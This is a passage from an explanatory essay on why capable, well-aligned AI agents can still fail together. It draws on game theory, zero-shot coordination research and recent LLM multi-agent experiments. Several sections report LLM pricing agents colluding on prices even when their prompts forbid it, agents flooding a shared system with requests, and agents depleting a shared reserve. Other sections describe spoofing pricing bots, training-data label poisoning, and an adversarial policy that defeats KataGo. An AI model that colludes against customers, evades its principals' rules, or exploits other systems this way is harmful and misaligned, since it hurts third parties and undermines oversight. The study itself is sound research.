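If one laboratory discovers that its rival is an ally, it will maximise their total output instead. Its best bid is then about 41% of the other's, so it cuts its bid to 1.38, and total output rises to 7.24. If the second laboratory learns the same thing, it cuts its bid to 0.57 and the total reaches 8.86. With further rounds, the bids shrink towards zero and the total approaches 10. Each step benefits the laboratory that takes it, so improving the agents one at a time removes the waste. If each laboratory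 really cared only about its own output, the bids of 3.33 would be an equilibrium, and telling them about each other's aims would change nothing.

Manheim likewise describes this as a conflict that neither side anticipates, and cites the economist Elinor Ostrom's view that people can limit the overuse of a shared resource only if they notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism. In the paper's example of research funding, the time spent competing for grants can cancel out their benefit. A less capable agent can also harm its own goal by winning resources that an ally would have used better.

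### Conventions, focal points and strangers

A convention solves the file-format problem. If a standards body specifies A for every program, each can reasonably expect the others to use it. But the convention has to be shared across the population, so a program that follows it perfectly gains nothing among programs built without it.

People often coordinate without an explicit convention. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that they do this by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. For example, two people who have to choose the same side of a coin usually choose heads. An agent can be good at spotting focal points, but they work only if its partner finds the same options obvious.

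Artificial agents may lack even that shared background. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied how to train agents to work with strangers at a first meeting. The usual method, self-play, trains an agent with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on conventions that a stranger wouldn't know. In the paper's example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers, but separately trained pairs settle on different ones. Strangers who pick among those nine at random score 0.11 on average, whereas they would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth.

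Other-Play finds such answers by shuffling labels that can be swapped without changing the game, separately for each player during training. Private conventions then stop working, so the agent learns a strategy that doesn't need them.

Hu and colleagues tested the method, Other-Play, on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Out of a maximum of 25 points, self-play agents averaged about 24 with their training partners but only 2.5 with separately trained agents. One agent had learned to hint at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your second card". Shuffling the colours raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.3, and adding a training task about which cards were playable raised it to 22.1. When paired with 20 members of a board game club, the best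 Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for a self-play agent.

The self-play agents were all excellent players, so this is a clear case in which individual skill doesn't guarantee that a group will play well together. The remedy also depends partly on what the other agents do. Hu and colleagues prove that Other-Play is the best choice for an agent whose partner also uses it. But if the partner always pulls the third lever, an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever scores nothing.

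Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible strategies can be equally good by Other-Play's standard, and that the method doesn't choose consistently between them. A tie-breaking rule fixes this only if everyone uses the same rule. Treutlein and colleagues observe that researchers in this area were trying to avoid arbitrary choices of that kind.

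An agent can also try to work out what its partner is doing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which language models coordinated significantly better when told to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. In a simulated kitchen, the agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) keeps updating its estimate of its teammate's current job and picks a complementary one. It outperformed two other agents based on language models in every kitchen layout, but agents trained by trial and error were stronger in most settings.

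This skill belongs to the individual agent and works well with a partner whose habits are steady, but two adaptive agents can still fail to coordinate. Suppose both file-exchange programs copy the format that the other used last time. If they start on A and B, they keep swapping formats and never match. If only one of them adapts, they match in the second round. If each instead tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, they match after two further rounds on average.

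### Copies of one model

Copies of one model might avoid these problems, since each copy can try to predict the others by asking what it would do itself. Ballestero and colleagues tested this by asking 16 language models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, others had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and others had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often, on average, two partners gave the same answer.

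| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. In the extreme case, two deterministic copies that receive the same input must give the same answer, even when they need to differ. Greater intelligence can't change this, because both copies would think of the same way to differ.

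Real models have some randomness but don't use it fully. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they should look for an obscure answer, yet copies often found the same one. When Ballestero and colleagues told each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Telling a model that it faced a copy of itself made little difference on average. Agreement also varied widely between models. When copies were supposed to differ, those of DeepSeek-R1 agreed in 11% of cases and those of Gemma 3 27B in 93%.

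Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in larger groups. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, so the large number of requests came from competition as well as similarity. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and developers.

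Similar agents can fail even when the task is simple. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave groups of identical agents the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously and could not exchange messages, GPT-5.2 agents got stuck in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in 90%, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random.

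Several changes nearly or completely solved the problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Change | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% |
| Even-numbered seats take the right fork first, odd-numbered seats the left | 0% |

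Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol around the model determines the outcome and the model's capability does not. Their results don't quite support this. GPT-5.2 got stuck far less often than Gemini under the same protocol, and the instruction to think about the others changes only how each agent reasons. The samples were also small, at 20 or 30 runs each. But the seating rule shows that copies may be able to follow the same instructions and still avoid getting stuck, as long as something outside them, such as a seat number, gives them different roles. Similarly, 30 coding agents could avoid name clashes if each added its own number to its branch names. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on such practices.

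The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models will interfere with each other less. Ballestero and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step were better at making different choices from one another, but *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make the group's results worse when resources are limited.

Similar agents are also worse at checking each other's work, which is one of the main reasons to use several. Three independent reviewers that each miss 10% of flaws will all miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time. If the reviewers are copies that miss the same flaws, together they still miss 10%. Using different models may help less than expected. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.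 The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, even though they make fewer mistakes.

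## Why can agents that serve different principals well leave everyone worse off?

Unlike copies of a model that work for one company, agents that work for different principals often have different goals. When they do, all the principals can dislike the outcome even if each agent serves its principal perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

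Suppose, similarly, that two rival shops each let an agent decide whether to run an expensive advertising campaign. Each campaign mainly draws customers from the other shop, so if both shops advertise, the campaigns cancel out. Each cell shows the first shop's profit, then the second's.

| | Second shop advertises | Second shop doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First shop advertises | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| First shop doesn't | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

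A shop earns 1 more by advertising than by not advertising, whatever its rival does. An agent that serves its shop well therefore advertises. In the only equilibrium, both shops advertise and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if neither advertised.

Making both agents more faithful to their shops lowers both shops' profits. Suppose both agents are careless and advertise only 80% of the time, at random. Each shop then earns 1.4 on average. If the first shop switches to an agent that always advertises, which is the more profitable action, its profit rises to 1.6 and its rival's falls to 0.8. When the rival makes the same switch, both earn 1. Each switch raises the profit of the shop that makes it by 0.2 and lowers the other shop's by 0.6.

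A designer could instead build an agent that holds back from advertising for the good of both shops, but if the rival's agent still advertises, the restrained agent's shop earns nothing. The payoffs already include everything the shopkeepers care about, including any concern they may have for each other, so that concern doesn't remove the problem. The failure is therefore structural in the sense defined earlier.

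This supports Hammond and colleagues' view that single-agent alignment is not enough. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) also lists the gap between single-agent and multi-agent safety among its 18 challenges.

### How much self-interest costs

The price of anarchy measures such losses by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome, usually as a ratio. For the two shops, the ratio is 3, because they could earn three times as much as they do.

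The economist Arthur Pigou's example of two roads gives a milder result. Commuters choose between a wide road, which always takes an hour, and a narrow road, which takes *x* hours when a share *x* of them use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the trip lasts an hour. The average time is (1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x*, which is lowest when *x* is 1/2. Half the commuters then need an hour and the other half need 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

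Better agents can cause this loss too. Suppose half the commuters take the wide road out of habit, and then all commuters install navigation apps that find the fastest route for their own driver. The drivers on the wide road switch to the narrow one, one by one, and each saves some time by switching, but the average trip grows from 45 minutes to an hour. If a single app sent its driver back to the wide road, nobody would notice a difference. A toll on the narrow road that drivers value at 30 minutes would restore the best split, but by changing the interaction rather than the apps.

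A low total doesn't always mean that everyone is worse off. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road. Both take the motorway and get 3 each. If they split up, they get 6 and 2, so the average rises to 4 and the price of anarchy is again 4/3. But the car on the beach road gets 2 instead of 3, so it would agree to split up only if it got something in return.

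### Bargaining with private values

Agents that can negotiate could try to arrange such deals. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that some worthwhile deals will still fail.

They consider a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but knows only the probabilities for the other. A trade is worthwhile if the buyer values the object more. An ideal bargaining scheme would meet three conditions:

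- It is voluntary, so neither party expects to lose by taking part once it knows its own value.
- It finances itself, without money from outside.
- It secures every worthwhile trade and no others.

According to the theorem, no scheme meets all three if the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within its own range, and the two ranges overlap.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including many rounds of offers or a trusted mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite can treat them all at once because of the revelation principle. Any procedure can be replaced by a mediator who asks both parties for their values, works out how they would have acted in the original procedure, and imposes the result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in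 which both parties do best by being honest.

A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, shows why the conditions clash when the buyer's and seller's values are both uniform between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade goes through, a buyer with value *v* trades whenever the seller's value is below *v*, which happens with probability *v*. A buyer with a slightly higher value, *v* + *d*, could pretend to have value *v* and gain *d* × *v* more than a buyer who really has that value, so she must gain at least as much by being honest. Adding up these steps from zero gives a buyer with value *v* an expected gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

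By the same reasoning, the seller also needs an average of 1/6. Honesty on both sides therefore requires an average of 1/3, but all the worthwhile trades together produce an average gain of only 1/6. An outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best scheme trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this by having both parties name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.583 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

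The best scheme achieves 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains from trade. Let *g* be the buyer's value minus the seller's. For positive *g*, its probability density is 1 − *g*. The scheme's average gain is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, while the possible gain is the integral from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The scheme misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

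Suppose a designer gives the seller an agent that always asks exactly what the object is worth to the seller. A buyer's agent that knows this does best by offering two thirds of the buyer's value. A strategic agent names whatever price serves its principal best against the other agent. The table shows the average gains under the same midpoint rule, with the seller's first.

| | Buyer's agent is honest | Buyer's agent is strategic |
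|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent is honest | 0.083, 0.083 | 0.037, 0.111 |
| Seller's agent is strategic | 0.111, 0.037 | 0.070, 0.070 |

Choosing how to bargain is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. If one agent bargains honestly, the total gain rises slightly, from 0.141 to 0.148, but the share going to that agent's principal falls by almost half.

The theorem shows that some loss is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the loss is large. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) points out that fixing the price at 1/2 captures 75% of the possible gains in the uniform case, and neither party can profit from lying. More generally, if both values come from the same distribution, fixing the price at that distribution's mean captures at least half of the possible gains. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) proves that the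 best feasible scheme always captures at least half.

The theorem also depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then allows every worthwhile trade. The textbook adds that one buyer facing one seller is the worst case, and that the loss per trader shrinks to zero as the market grows. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* credits this result to a long series of papers since 1985. Agents that trade in a large market should therefore each lose less than agents that negotiate in pairs.

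### Why rational parties fight

A failed sale leaves both parties where they started, but other failed negotiations can end in a fight. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states go to war even though war harms both sides. Fearon notes that the analysis parallels work on why companies go to court. A lawsuit makes the numbers easy to follow.

Suppose one company sues another for 100 and has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial costs each side 20. The claimant expects to gain 40 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 80, so both would prefer any settlement between 40 and 80 to a trial. Fearon shows that such settlements exist between states under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can keep rational states from reaching one.

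The first is private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the claimant knows whether its chance of winning is 90% or 30%, but the defendant doesn't. A strong claimant expects 70 from a trial and a weak one expects 10. If the defendant can make one final offer, it can offer 70, which both would accept, or 10, which only a weak claimant would accept. The lower offer is cheaper on average if the chance of facing a strong claimant is below 60%. Strong claimants then go to trial, and the two sides waste 40 on legal costs. Announcing that its case is strong doesn't help a strong claimant, because a weak one would say the same. The strong claimant would have to show its evidence, which may give the defendant time to prepare an answer.

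Second, the parties may be unable to commit to a bargain. A fast-growing company might promise not to reopen a settlement next year, when it will be stronger. If nothing holds it to that promise, its rival may prefer to fight now. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that cannot be divided are also commitment problems. The parties could toss a coin for the prize instead of fighting, as long as the loser was sure to accept the result.

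Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start because they enjoy the benefits while their populations suffer the losses. These are failures of single-agent alignment, with the leader as agent and the population as principal. Fearon considers such wars very important in practice, but these failures aren't needed to explain war, since leaders who serve their states faithfully can still end up fighting.

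### Separating control from cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues combine both kinds of failure in one model, which they call a delegation game. Each principal hands all its decisions to one agent, and the agents play a game whose outcome matters to the principals. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, and a cooperation failure occurs when the agents don't work well together. Each kind can come from a lack of alignment or capability, so the model has four measures, each from 0 to 1.

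| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's |
| Individual capability | How well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another |
| Collective capability | How far the agents rise above the worst equilibrium towards the best total outcome |

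Sourbut and colleagues measure individual alignment by rescaling the payoffs of agent and principal to a common size, taking the distance between them, and subtracting half of it from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. If an agent could get anything from 2 to 10 given the others' actions, and it gets 8, its individual capability is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. The two shops average 1 in equilibrium and 3 at best, so if their agents are otherwise perfect and average 2, their collective capability is 0.5.

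The main theorem sets an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of the best possible:

loss ≤ *M* + *r*[(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*

*M* is the part due to misaligned agents, and it disappears when every agent's individual alignment is 1. *CC* is collective capability. The agents' average payoff is *w*\* in the best outcome, *w*₀ in the worst equilibrium of perfectly capable agents, and *w*ₑ in the worst equilibrium given the agents' actual capabilities. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. *R* corrects for differences between agents in how their payoffs are scaled relative to their principals', and it can be zero if those scales match.

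In the advertising game, faithful and capable agents make *M* and *w*₀ − *w*ₑ both zero. This leaves a limit of (1 − *CC*) × 2, so the whole loss comes from poor cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, meaning that when any three are fixed, the fourth can still take any value. Better individual alignment therefore implies nothing about how well the agents cooperate.

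The loss can be almost total. In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. Two agents that are each perfectly aligned and capable both defect, so each gets 0.98 less than if they had cooperated, a loss of 98% of the range between the best and worst payoffs.

Even agents with very similar preferences can leave everyone much worse off, as the traveller's dilemma shows. In a common version, two agents each name an amount from $2 to $100. If the amounts match, both agents receive that amount. Otherwise, the agent who named the lower amount receives $2 more than it, and the other receives $2 less than it. If both name $100, either can gain by naming $99 and receiving $101. Undercutting pays in the same way at every matching amount above $2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name $2. In the version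 that Sourbut and colleagues analyse, collective alignment, a measure of how similar the agents' preferences are, approaches 1 as the number of options grows, and so does the share of welfare lost.

In tests of the theory on random games with about ten outcomes, the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures when the other three were held at 0.9. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

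Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is, in general, both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. It is sufficient partly by definition, because perfectly capable agents with a collective capability of 1 have reached their best total outcome. Collective capability doesn't distinguish between agents that got there through communication, binding commitments, norms or institutions. It is therefore useful for diagnosing a group, but the designer of one agent cannot simply add it to that agent. Even perfect scores may favour principals whose agents' payoffs weigh more heavily in the total.

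### Language models sharing an energy reserve

Recent experiments put language models in situations like these. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had four copies of one model manage electricity for four simulated households with a shared reserve. Each household needed 10 kWh at night and could store a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh. The remaining 2.75 kWh per household, or 11 kWh for the group, had to be taken from the reserve or saved by switching things off.

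The reserve could hold 60 kWh and refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty. The researchers told each agent to maintain its own household's service and mentioned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but they didn't tell the agents to preserve it. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds.

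The researchers varied how fast the reserve regrew and ran each model ten times at each speed. The table shows the average shortfall below half full, on a scale where 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half full and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Fastest regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
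| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could match the 11 kWh of demand, and overused it when regrowth could not. At the slowest regrowth speed, 29 of 30 runs nearly emptied it. Cutting demand from 11 to 9.17 kWh a night would have prevented this. That is a saving of 1.83 kWh, or 0.46 kWh per household, which is less than 5% of what each used. One agent could in principle have made the whole saving, but its own household would then have given up all 1.83 kWh.

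Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe this as a failure of the system, and it was certainly harmful to the group. However, their own calculations suggest that it was not a pure prisoner's dilemma. They worked out what purely self-interested households would do, depending on how much weight they gave to the future. If each round counted for 95% as much as the one before, self-interest alone preserved the reserve at every speed. At 90%, it produced shortfalls of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two slowest speeds, close to those of the models. (The calculations assume an endless run and fairly simple strategies, so the match is only approximate.)

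So the models may have failed partly because they planned poorly for their own households, a problem that a better agent could correct. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's shortfall at the slowest speed fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT and Grok did not improve. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, and they had no way to make agreements. The experiment therefore doesn't show what better agents with a shared channel would do.

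### Sellers that collude

The agents in the energy experiment hurt their own principals by failing to cooperate, but in a market, agents can also do harm by cooperating too well. In Anthropic's pricing game, described earlier, the sellers agreed on minimum prices when they had a private channel and matched one another's public prices when they had no such channel. Each seller bought the product at a wholesale price of 10, and one agent with a private channel said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

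If the sellers met only once, they should end up charging little more than 10, since any seller with a higher price would lose its customers to a slightly cheaper rival. If they meet repeatedly, they can keep the price higher. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 30 customers equally, so each earns 50 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all the customers and earns about 150 that round, 100 more than before. If the others respond by dropping to the wholesale price for good, it loses 50 in every later round. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if the sellers expect to meet for more than two further rounds and care equally about each. With eight sellers, they need to expect more than seven further rounds.

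A public price list helps sustain such an arrangement, because everyone can see a cut immediately and match it. But matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, since competition also pushes sellers of identical goods towards a single price. Customers suffer only if the price stays well above cost.

Economists knew of the danger before language models. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues reported that simple pricing programs that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

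Collusion differs from the other failures here because it benefits the principals at their customers' expense, so agents that are better at raising their sellers' profits may collude more. If a seller had instructed its agent to obey competition law, collusion would count as a failure of single-agent alignment. But *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that prohibiting collusion in the agents' prompts may not stop it when it is profitable, whereas outside enforcement can reduce it.

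### Repetition, side payments and contracts

An economist might object that these examples leave out what lets people who don't trust each other do business. Rivals meet repeatedly, pay each other for concessions, and sign contracts that courts enforce, and each of these can turn a bad equilibrium into a good one.

Suppose the two shops decide about advertising every week, and each holds back until the other advertises, then advertises forever. Holding back earns 3 a week, while cheating earns 4 once and 1 a week after that. Holding back is better if next week's profit counts for at least a third as much as this week's. Results of this kind, known as folk theorems, apply widely when the future matters enough.

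But repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If both shops always advertise, neither gains by stopping alone, so the bad outcome is still an equilibrium of the repeated game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents could talk to each other, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. The same calculation that makes it worthwhile for shops to limit advertising can also make it worthwhile for firms to keep to a cartel.

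Side payments work for the two self-driving cars. If the car on the motorway pays 2 to the car on the beach road, each ends up with 4 instead of 3. A contract works for the shops. If each agrees to pay a fine of 2 for advertising, a shop that advertises gets 2 instead of 4 when its rival holds back, and −1 instead of 1 when its rival advertises. Each shop then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

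These remedies don't prevent every failure. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the buyer and seller can already pay each other and follow any enforceable procedure, yet some worthwhile trades still fail. Earlier work that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss showed that the parties can secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy if they sign a binding contract before they learn their own values, though a party may regret signing once it learns its value. Contracts can similarly solve Fearon's commitment problem, but not the problem of private information. Fearon accepts that repeated dealings can help with private information if they are similar enough for the parties to build a reputation.

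The objection therefore shows that these failures can be avoided. They could still be structural, because courts, fines and repeated relationships work by changing the interaction between the agents.

### What one designer could change

Each result depends on assumptions, and some of them are partly within the control of whoever designs a single agent.

| Result | Main assumptions | Could one agent's designer change them? |
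|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The agents act once, at the same time, with no binding agreement | Not by making the agent more faithful or more restrained |
| Pigou's roads | Drivers ignore the delay they cause to others | Only for one driver, with almost no effect on traffic |
| Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem | Independent private values in overlapping ranges, voluntary trade, no subsidy | Partly, because an agent could prove its principal's value |
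| Fearon's private information | Each side hides what it knows and has a reason to mislead | Partly, if the agent can prove what it knows |
| Fearon's commitment problem | Nothing holds the parties to a bargain | Possibly, if others can verify that the agent will keep its word |
| Sourbut and colleagues' bound | Each principal delegates everything to one agent, and the agents play a single game | The designer can reduce only that agent's share of the control failures |

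A principal can lose money when its agent proves a private value. If the seller's agent proves that the object is worth 0.5 to the seller, the buyer's agent can offer just over 0.5 whenever the object is worth more than that to the buyer. Every worthwhile trade then goes through, but the buyer keeps nearly all the gain. The seller's designer has little reason to build such an agent unless the buyer pays for the information in advance.

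Commitment is more promising. Suppose the first shop's agent can see what the second shop does before acting, and has visibly bound itself to do the same. The second shop then earns 1 if it advertises and 3 if it doesn't, so its agent holds back purely out of self-interest, and both shops earn 3. This changes the game, but the designer of one agent can make the change, provided the other agent can check the commitment. Checking may be easier for software than for people, since one program can sometimes inspect another's code before acting.

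## Can one agent be designed so that no other can exploit it?

A program that lets others read its code can prove that it will keep its commitments, but the code may also show them how to exploit the program. Three of Manheim's failure modes involve an opponent exploiting a victim: adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option.

In adversarial optimisation, the opponent works out how the victim makes decisions and arranges real events to exploit this. Some electricity markets, for example, set prices with an optimisation program whose criteria everyone knows. The owner of a power plant can predict how the program will respond to a shortage and schedule maintenance for when it will raise prices most. According to Manheim, the energy company Enron legally manipulated prices in this way. In financial markets, a trader can make real trades that automated rivals mistake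 for the start of a trend, then profit when they join in.

Spoofing uses false evidence instead. For example, a trader might illegally post orders it plans to cancel, so that others react to demand that doesn't exist. Filtering hides true evidence, for instance when a trader uses private markets for deals that would reveal information. Commenters on Eisen's blog post noticed that the booksellers' pricing programs could be spoofed too. If a program always slightly undercuts the lowest rival price, a buyer could post a fake listing at $10 and get the real book for just under that.

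Goal co-option, where the opponent takes over the victim's computer or data, calls for ordinary computer security. Manheim cites an experiment in which changing a limited number of labels in the training data severely damaged a classifier. Spoofing, filtering and adversarial optimisation leave the victim's program intact, so a designer can try to make that program harder to fool.

### Steering a victim towards noise

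In one of Manheim's models, a victim wants the option with the highest true value *x* but sees only a measurement *X*, which is normally distributed around *x*. The opponent knows which options have noisier measurements and wants the victim to choose one with a low *x*. It steers the victim towards the noisier options, because a bad option can get the best score only through a large error.

Suppose a purchasing agent always picks the supplier with the highest rating. One supplier is worth 10 and has an accurate rating of 10. An opponent can add suppliers that are worth 6, with ratings that are equally likely to be 0 or 12 and so are correct on average.

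| Noisy suppliers added | Chance that the agent picks one | Average rating of its choice | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 11.75 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 11.94 | 6.1 |

The agent's metric improves as its results get worse. A better agent could rate every supplier four times and take the average. A noisy supplier then beats 10 only if all four ratings are 12, which happens one time in 16. With three noisy suppliers, this raises the average true value of the supplier the agent picks from 6.5 to 9.3. But the opponent can add more noisy suppliers, and about 32 of them bring that value back down to 6.5.

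An agent that refuses any supplier with such variable ratings gets 10 every time, no matter how many the opponent adds. But it also turns away excellent suppliers whose ratings happen to vary.

### Guarantees in two-player games

The cautious purchasing agent chooses the option with the best worst case. In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which justifies this approach in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player gains, the other loses. If the number of strategies is finite, the game has a value, which is an average payoff that one player can guarantee against any opponent and that the other can prevent the first from exceeding. Both players may need to choose at random to achieve this.

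Suppose a guard can protect one of two warehouses each night, and a thief raids one of them. One holds goods worth 3 and the other holds goods worth 1. A guard who always protects the richer warehouse loses 1 every night, because the thief can raid the poorer one. But a guard who protects the richer warehouse with probability 3/4 loses 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average if the thief raids it, and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 if the thief raids the poorer one. Even a thief who has read the guard's instructions can't take more than 0.75 on average, as long as each night's random choice stays secret.

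An almost unexploitable agent has been designed for heads-up limit Texas Hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported that the game was "essentially weakly solved". They had computed a strategy so close to perfect that a lifetime of play would not reveal the difference.

The program found the strategy by playing against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total of its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have won by taking that action instead. It then chose actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies played this way approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

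A strategy with this guarantee can still lose on average, but the guarantee limits how much. Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer has an advantage, so a perfect player who never deals loses on average to another perfect player.

### Where the guarantee runs out

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects an agent from the others acting together. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1, and if all three match, nobody pays. When all three choose at random, each breaks even on average and none can gain by changing strategy alone. But two players could secretly toss one coin and both play the result. Whatever strategy the third player uses, it will then differ from them half the time and lose 1 per round on average.

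Outside zero-sum games, an agent can choose the strategy with the best worst case, but the result may be poor. In the advertising game described earlier, a shop guarantees itself at least 1 by advertising, while holding back guarantees nothing. But a shop that always advertises to secure this guarantee can't reach the outcome where both hold back and earn 3. Similarly, an agent that refuses every deal can't be cheated, but it gains nothing from trade.

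Even in two-player zero-sum games, an agent that plays safe fails to take full advantage of weak opponents. If the thief always raids the poorer warehouse, a guard playing the minimax strategy still loses 0.75 a night. A guard who noticed the habit could protect that warehouse every night and lose nothing. But if the thief was only pretending to be predictable, the thief could then take 3 from the other warehouse.

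Some designers try to build agents that are hard to exploit but can still exploit weaker opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against strong opponents, its own past versions, and deliberately flawed players based on common human habits. The strong opponents are meant to give it a sound basic strategy, while the flawed ones teach it to win more than equilibrium play would.

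### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Von Neumann's theorem also covers Go, so a strategy that no opponent can exploit must exist. But the game is far too large for anyone to compute that strategy, and the strongest programs learn by playing against themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues tested whether such strength makes a program hard to exploit. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

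Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. While searching for a move, the adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won over 97% of games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, yet amateur players could beat it. Because it had an accurate model of KataGo to exploit, it did not need to play Go well in general.

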